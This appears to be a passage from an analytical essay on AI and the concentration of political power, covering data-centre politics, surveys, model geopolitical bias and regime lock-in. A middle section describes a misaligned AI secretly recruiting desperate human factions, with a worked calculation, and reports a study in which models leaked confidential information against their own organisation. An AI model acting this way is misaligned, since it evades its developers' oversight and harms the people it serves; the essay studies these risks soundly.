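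Opposition to data centres had clearer results in the elections than fear of job losses. In August, Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future, announced a campaign to defend data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the campaign would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group said it had $50 million in the bank, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026). In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, including an Ohio ban on building them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers.

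In August, those researchers had surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 65% opposed having a data centre in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Among opponents, 48% planned to vote for the local Democrat in the House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

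This does not prove that data centres changed many votes. Some people may have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre nearby but still voted Republican. In its wider account of the election, CBS News (2026) attributed the Democrats' victory mainly to the economy and disapproval of Trump.

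People can also oppose a data centre without opposing AI. When the researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the price of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Someone can vote against a data centre and still use a chatbot that runs in another state. If enough places refuse data centres, companies may build them abroad, which would make the United States more dependent on other countries. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise US companies that built them abroad.

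Autocracies can create constituencies that favour AI even without elections. The Chinese facial-recognition companies that Beraja and colleagues studied gained from police contracts, so they had good reason to want more. Their neighbours and employees have fewer ways to object than voters in Ohio. A party leader can also reward such companies without building a majority for the policy.

### Employees and the White House accord

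AI companies are also divided internally. Current and former OpenAI employees gave money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic strategists set up in June to oppose Leading the Future. So did John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. In July, employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development. Staff have leverage while their skills are scarce because they can leave for a competitor. If AI took over most AI research, they would lose much of that leverage, and executives could more easily ignore such a letter.

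The rival companies can still act together when the government wants them to. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", commits each company to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. Anthropic signed four days after a federal court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The companies and the president evidently all wanted a public agreement, even while some of them were suing or campaigning against each other.

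An agreement without legal force can suit both sides, because companies avoid binding rules and a president gains informal influence that he doesn't have to share with Congress. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), by the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, argues that large technology firms and populist politicians both see regulators and independent courts as obstacles to speed. The accord fits this argument to the extent that no regulator or court can enforce it. But Fortunato describes incentives and does not measure how often they lead to an alliance. AI companies may also spend millions against one another, as in the fight over Bores.

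### Attitudes to AI in richer and poorer countries

In the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, an international survey, 85% of respondents in China agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks (Malay Mail, 2026). The share was 70% in Malaysia, 44% in Western Europe and 38% in the United States, with a global average of 55%.

The Chinese figure may be too high. AI is a national priority in China, and people may hesitate to criticise it in a survey. Ipsos also surveys people online, so its respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population.

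A larger survey suggests that people in poorer countries are less worried about AI but not more enthusiastic about it. Pew Research Center surveyed more than 40,000 adults between February and May 2026, though none in China. The table compares the medians for 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries, using figures from Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026).

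| Share of adults | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to reduce jobs | 55% | 36% |
| Are unsure about its effect on jobs | 22% | 34% |
| Expect a wider gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Are more concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| Are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |

Much of the difference comes from people who have not formed an opinion. Akshita Singh reports in *India less worried about AI job losses than richer nations, data shows* that 39% of adults in India had heard or read nothing about AI, and 35% were unsure how it would affect jobs. People were more likely to expect AI to cut jobs than to add them in 34 of the 37 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026).

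The public is therefore likely to be receptive to a government that promises more AI in China, if the Ipsos figure is right, and sceptical of one in the United States. In many poorer countries, the public is not yet either receptive or sceptical. People there may come to share the worries of richer countries as they learn more, since in about half of the countries Pew surveyed, those who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses.

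### Liking a product and trusting a bloc

People who like a Chinese chatbot may not want China to set the rules. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most respondents thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust. The pollster was Public First, a London consultancy according to *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026). It is not the American political group of the same name.

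People's trust in a government to regulate AI seems to follow their general opinion of that government. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found this pattern for China, the United States and the European Union in all 12 countries it covered. In Peru, 57% of people with a positive view of China trusted it to regulate AI effectively, compared with 26% of those with a negative view. Good experiences with AI might improve people's opinion of the country that made it, but a single survey cannot rule out that their opinion of the country shapes how they judge its AI instead.

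The results depend heavily on which countries are surveyed. In those 12 mostly middle-income countries, a median of 43% of people trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. A year earlier, in 25 other countries, the order was reversed, with 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. Because the surveys covered different countries, they do not show that China has overtaken the others.

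Opinions of the blocs themselves have changed, for reasons that probably have little to do with AI. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Canadians who viewed the United States favourably fell from 57% to 33%, while the share who viewed China favourably rose from 14% to 44%. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) found a similar reversal in many of the 36 countries it surveyed, along with falling confidence in the American president. The best-known chatbots were American throughout this period, so any goodwill they earned did not outweigh objections to US policy. Rivalry with China was not a strong argument for AI inside the United States. A Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message failed where the party most needed it.

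Some users become attached to an AI system. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Those users were pressuring a company, but they could become a political constituency if a government threatened to ban or redesign a model they relied on. A foreign developer might then have defenders among that government's citizens. None of these surveys tested this possibility. A useful study would follow people before and after they started using a Chinese or American model, and compare changes in their view of that country with changes among non-users.

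### Models' preferences between countries

AI systems can also favour one country over another in their answers, whatever their users think. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², so that the chance of the model choosing outcome A over outcome B is

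Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. Larger models' choices fitted this formula well and were rarely circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Some outcomes involved different numbers of lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of N lives is a ln N + b, where a measures how much the model responds to the number and b differs between countries. This let them calculate how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o, which an American company built, seemed to rank American lives near the bottom. It appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and to value Chinese lives more than American ones.

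The ratio of ten to one sounds more extreme than the choices behind it may have been. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

e^((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

Suppose the difference in b is 0.69 and each outcome has a variance of 1. The model then chooses Japan about 69% of the time when offered equal numbers of lives. This moderate preference produces a ratio of ten to one if a is 0.3, but only two to one if a is 1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore seem to place very different values on people's lives.

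The format of a question also affects the answer, since a model that must answer A or B cannot reply that all lives count equally. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent values changed considerably with the format of the question. Even if a model answers consistently in one format, those answers may not predict what it will do when a user asks for help in ordinary language.

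The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, tested the practical advice models give, which is closer to how a government might use them. It put 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances to seven models, and varied the countries involved. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

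It is hard to say which bloc the models' advice favours, because advice to use force could help Washington win a crisis or draw it into a disastrous war. The models may have learned to give this advice from a written record that contains many American and British interventions. The benchmark tested models from 2024, and later versions may give different advice.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* tested which side models favour in disputes between the United States and China. It used English and Chinese versions of each question, both in a positive and a reversed form. A model that answers consistently should agree with one form and disagree with the other. American models mostly favoured the United States and Chinese models mostly favoured China, but several favoured the other side when the language or form of the question changed.

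That result need not contradict GPT-4o's apparent preference for Chinese over American lives, because the two tests measure different things. A model can defend US policy on Taiwan and still choose to save people in poorer countries, so no single number can capture how pro-American it is. Developers can also change such leanings in post-training, so a leaning found in one version may disappear in the next.

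### A leaning is not yet a goal

A bias in advice is a tendency to give some answers more often than others. For example, a model would be biased if it gave Chinese officials slightly better negotiating advice than American ones. A goal is an outcome that a system works towards in different situations, changing its methods when something gets in the way. If the same model also altered an American report without instructions, tried another route when a check stopped it, and hid what it had done, it would be reasonable to conclude that it was pursuing a goal.

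A model's bias can affect the balance between blocs even if the model has no goal of favouring one. If 1,000 officials each relied on the same model for a close decision, and its bias changed 5% of those decisions, 50 would change in the same direction. Human advisers' biases differ, so they partly cancel out. Governments can look for bias in a model by swapping the country names in a request and comparing the answers. A goal would be harder to find this way, because a system that recognised the test could answer neutrally and still favour one bloc in real use.

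An AI could favour one side because someone deliberately gave it a secret loyalty. A misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, could also come to favour one side for its own reasons.

### An AI that looks for human allies

Holden Karnofsky suggested in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems trying to gain power could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment. An AI might need such allies because it has no legal rights and few ways to act in the physical world. A political faction or a government could give it computing power and protect it from shutdown. In return, the AI could offer to hack its ally's opponents, design weapons or plan the ally's campaign.

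An AI seeking a human ally would do better to look for one desperate enough to accept its help than one with any particular politics. Suppose a faction has a 20% chance of winning power alone and a 60% chance with the AI's help, but there is a 50% chance that the AI will betray it after victory. Accepting help raises its chance of winning and keeping power to 30%, so it accepts. A stronger faction with an 80% chance alone and 95% with the AI would end up with only 47.5%, so it refuses. By this reasoning, a bloc that is losing the AI race would be more tempted than the bloc that is ahead, and a ruler about to lose office would be more tempted than a secure one.

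The conjecture assumes that the AI has goals that last long enough to make a bargain worthwhile, that its copies will honour the same bargain, and that it can communicate with the faction without its developer noticing. The faction must also believe the AI's promises, although the AI could later break them and no court would enforce them. A government with strong monitoring or several competing AI systems might discover the plan early. A desperate government may care less about these risks, but it may also have less computing power to offer.

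*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, bears on part of the conjecture. The researchers gave models a goal and placed them in a fictional company whose new strategy conflicted with it. The models could then leak confidential military information to another company that still shared the goal. All the models tested did so at least some of the time, though some did so rarely. They sided with outsiders against their own organisation even when nobody had threatened to replace them.

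But the researchers supplied the goal, invented both companies and arranged the opportunity. No model had to find an ally, negotiate terms or keep a promise for months. The studies of lives and foreign policy are even weaker evidence, because they measured answers to questions and gave the models nothing to gain. A better test would let an AI agent choose among several human groups during a long task, without giving it a goal that favours one of them, and check whether it sought resources in exchange for help. Evidence from real politics may be harder to get, because a faction that accepted such an offer would have good reason to keep it secret.

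## Whether concentrated power would last

A faction that won power, with or without an AI's help, would still have to keep it. Rulers have lost power through death, plots within their own circle, revolts, and defeat by foreign armies. Some regimes ended because their leaders stopped believing in them. AI could make each of these endings less likely. Lock-in, in which nobody can change a regime or its goals for a very long time, would require making all of them extremely unlikely.

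### How small the risks would have to be

Suppose a regime has a 6% chance of ending each year, made up of 3% from insiders, 1% from revolt, 1% from the ruler's death, 0.5% from foreign defeat and 0.5% from a change of belief among its leaders. If the yearly chance h stays constant, the regime survives T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The table shows how many years pass before that probability falls to one half.

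| Case | Yearly chance of ending | Even chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 6% | 11 years |
| AI cuts the risk from insiders, revolt and death tenfold | 1.5% | 46 years |
| AI cuts all five risks tenfold | 0.6% | 115 years |
| Risk needed to last a millennium | 0.07% | about 1,000 years |
| Risk needed to last a million years | 0.00007% | about 1 million years |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As AI reduces some risks, the others soon make up most of the danger that remains. In the second row, foreign defeat and lost belief account for two-thirds of the remaining danger, up from one-sixth.

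AI seems best suited to reduce the three risks in that row. Insiders removed most of the autocrats in Svolik's count, and a ruler who had obedient machines and watched his officers closely would have less to fear from insiders. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would have no force if machines did all economic and military work. But a regime that still needed some workers, such as electricians, would remain vulnerable to their strikes.

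### Caplan on succession

A ruler's death matters mostly because of who comes next. This is the central argument of economist Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian regimes try to remake what people believe and to control nearly every part of their lives. It took foreign armies to remove Hitler, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions starved under them. Their successors then relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that grew beyond his control. Caplan argues that the new leaders did this because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain the system, not because it had become unworkable.

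They had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can keep its future leaders from seeing it by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule would be much more stable if it covered the whole world, or if a few totalitarian states divided the world among them, because there would be no freer, richer country to compare with and no rival advancing faster.

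Caplan expected better surveillance to do little to prolong such regimes, because the people who end them are sceptics inside the party who hide their doubts. He worried more about brain scans that could expose these sceptics, genetic selection for obedience, and medicine that kept a dictator alive indefinitely. Language models might be a cheap substitute for brain scans, since a security service could use them to search decades of a candidate's messages for signs of doubt. But a careful sceptic would leave few signs, and no search could identify a sincere believer who will change his mind after taking office.

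AI might also ease the choice between opening up and falling behind. A closed country whose AI systems did good research could keep up without sending its officials abroad. An autocracy made rich by AI might not need to close at all. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which try less to control what people think, can often allow contact with foreigners because their citizens live reasonably well.

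The historical evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation, and historians disagree about its cause. Chris Miller, whose account Sergei Guriev reviews in *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, argues that Gorbachev understood China's reforms and tried to copy them, but powerful farming and industrial lobbies blocked him. If Miller is right, Soviet economic failure mattered more than Caplan allows. An autocrat whose AI ran the farms and factories might not face such lobbies.

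North Korea is also a problem for Caplan's account, because one family has kept a harsh dictatorship through two successions despite having a far richer South Korea next door. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a reader doubts that keeping power in the family reliably solves the problem of succession, since a brutal founder may have a milder son and there are few relatives to choose from. An AI successor would avoid that difficulty.

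### Storing a regime's goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a regime might do without human successors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. A constitution or a holy book is too short to settle every future question, so later readers can bend its meaning. Deng, for example, described his market reforms as socialism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that a regime could instead store its goals in an AI system able to judge new cases, or in a detailed simulation of a human mind, if that becomes possible. Other AI systems would carry out the goals, and the regime could compare those systems with the stored original and reset any that had drifted.

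Keeping the original intact would be relatively easy. Suppose a government keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, and at the end of each year resets them all to match the majority. It loses the original only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, a chance of about 1 in 100,000. With 11 copies, the chance is about 1 in 2 billion. Human institutions have no comparable way to preserve a regime's aims, because each generation of officials has to learn them.

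Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution that used AGI could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this would be technically feasible. They assume that AGI exists, that its developers can give it the goals they intend, and that the institution has such overwhelming economic and military power that no outsider can destroy it. It might have that power, for instance, because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up.

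Copying also protects only against random damage, so any mistake in the original would be in all 11 copies. A stored mind that never learned would have to judge the problems of the year 3000 with knowledge from the year it was made. If it could learn, its goals could change. Comparing it with the original would reveal the change, but somebody would still have to decide whether the new goals improved on the original ones or violated them.

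### Who may change the instructions

A ruler who set up this system would have to decide whether anyone could change its goals later. If his heirs could, one of them might use that power to reform the regime, as Gorbachev did. If nobody could, the regime would be safe from reformers, but it would also be unable to correct a fault in the AI, which might harm the ruler himself first. The more a ruler distrusts his AI, the more he will want to keep a way to change it, which a reforming successor could also use.

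80,000 Hours suggests that such distrust could make power-seekers less willing to attempt a takeover with AI, because a misaligned system might turn on them. A reckless ruler might go ahead anyway, and the fear would disappear if AI developers learned to give their systems exactly the goals they wanted. Progress in making AI reliable would therefore remove one of the main obstacles to lock-in, although it would also prevent many other disasters.

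A regime that depended on AI would also be vulnerable in new ways. If a single model ran the army, the treasury and the power grid, a flaw in it could disable all three at once. If the regime used several separate models instead, the people who controlled them could become rivals.

Officials' fear of reporting bad news has led dictators into enormous mistakes, and AI that learns from frightened people could lead to more of them. It is less clear that such mistakes end regimes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and still died in office 12 years later. Hitler's declaration of war on the United States helped destroy him because it brought a powerful rival into the war against him. Errors seem to bring down a regime mainly when a rival can exploit them. A world government would have no rival to defeat it, so it could stagnate for centuries, though it could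 still blunder into a plague or lose control of its own machines.

### The splitting problem

Removing every outside rival would probably take an alliance, and the allies would have to trust one another. Davidson raises this difficulty in his Forethought paper on whether one country could outgrow the world. Imagine 100 people who each control 1% of world output. If growth favours the larger group strongly enough, 51 of them can form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 economically irrelevant. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. If this continued, the group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and then 2. Anyone who sees this coming has a reason to refuse to join at the start and keep a safe 1%.

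Whether they refuse depends on their attitude to risk. If each of the 51 is equally likely to survive the later splits, each would get 1/51 of the world's output on average, almost twice what they had. But each would also have about a 96% chance of ending up with practically nothing. A cautious person would turn that down, though a gambler might accept. Davidson compares such gamblers to coup plotters, who break the law even though this makes it easier for someone else to overthrow them later.

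A ruling group may also stop splitting before only one member is left. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, found that under majority rule a ruling group of three can hold together, while a group of two generally cannot. In a pair, the stronger member can expel the other, even if the difference in power is slight. In a group of three where no member holds a majority of the power, two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because he knows he would be expelled next.

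The same reasoning extends to larger groups whose members are almost equally strong. A group of four, five or six is unstable because three of its members can take over and then hold together. A group of seven is stable because any majority of it would itself split, so the members who would lose out in that split refuse to join. Each stable size is one more than twice the last, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. In Davidson's example, a bloc of 51 would therefore not last, because 31 of its members could expel the other 20 and form a stable group. But 63 of the 100 people could exclude the other 37 and stop there, so the fear of being expelled next does not protect everybody.

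This result assumes that members cannot buy one another's support. In *Political Equality, Coalition Formation, and Economic Performance in Autocracies*, Yang Yao allows such payments and finds that a ruling coalition resists splitting only if its member groups have similar power relative to the autocrat's. AI could easily upset that balance, for example by making the minister who controls the data centres far stronger than his colleagues.

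Davidson gives three more reasons why the prospect of later splits might not deter a bloc. He finds two of them, shared ideology and government power, especially convincing.

A bloc united by a belief such as democracy could still split, even if its members expect that no smaller group among them will find an equally strong cause that excludes the rest. People who agree on a cause can disagree bitterly about what it requires. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, and by 1969 their troops were shooting at each other. A bloc of democracies would also have to impoverish other people on purpose, which Davidson himself thinks would offend many Americans.

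If a single country's economy outgrew the rest of the world's, its government could stop half of that economy from breaking away. This is a good reason to think companies and regions would not split off, but members of the governing bloc could still try to push one another out. The argument also doesn't apply to an alliance, which has no common government, and Davidson considers an alliance led by the United States the most likely to try to outgrow the rest of the world.

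Finally, the members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. Before excluding anyone, each would have to be sure that the AI enforcing the promise was not secretly loyal to another member. But if the technology worked for 51 people, it should also work for all 100, who could promise not to exclude each other. The other 49 would have strong reason to propose this, and the more cautious of the 51 would have good reason to accept.

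### Decades or forever

Caplan put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He called this guesswork, but his estimate depended heavily on the number of independent countries: 0.1% if it never fell, and 25% if it fell to one. He doubted that AI could reduce the number to one, because modern communications would stop the leading country from keeping its breakthrough to itself for long enough. The leading countries and companies of 2026 are only months ahead, which supports his view for now, but a much faster acceleration in AI progress might not.

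There is a fairly strong case that AI could help an autocracy last decades longer, even without AGI, perfect obedience or control of the world. A nuclear-armed autocracy is already hard to conquer. If it also used AI to watch its officers closely, arrest organisers early and rely less on its citizens' taxes, it would weaken several of the usual causes of collapse. It could still fall because of a reforming heir, a split among its leaders or a failure of its AI.

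A regime that nobody could ever end would have to automate nearly all the work that people could refuse to do, trust its AI enough to give up the power to change that AI, settle the rivalries among its own members, and eliminate or absorb every outside competitor. No existing state is close to meeting any of these conditions. The arguments for permanence show only that such a regime may be possible with technology that does not yet exist, not that a dictator with good AI would achieve it.

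But a regime would not have to meet all the conditions on the day it took power. If AI helped it survive for fifty years, it could use that time to improve its machines and wait for a rival to make a mistake. Its rivals and its own dissatisfied officials would have the same time to act against it, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether they still had AI systems of their own.
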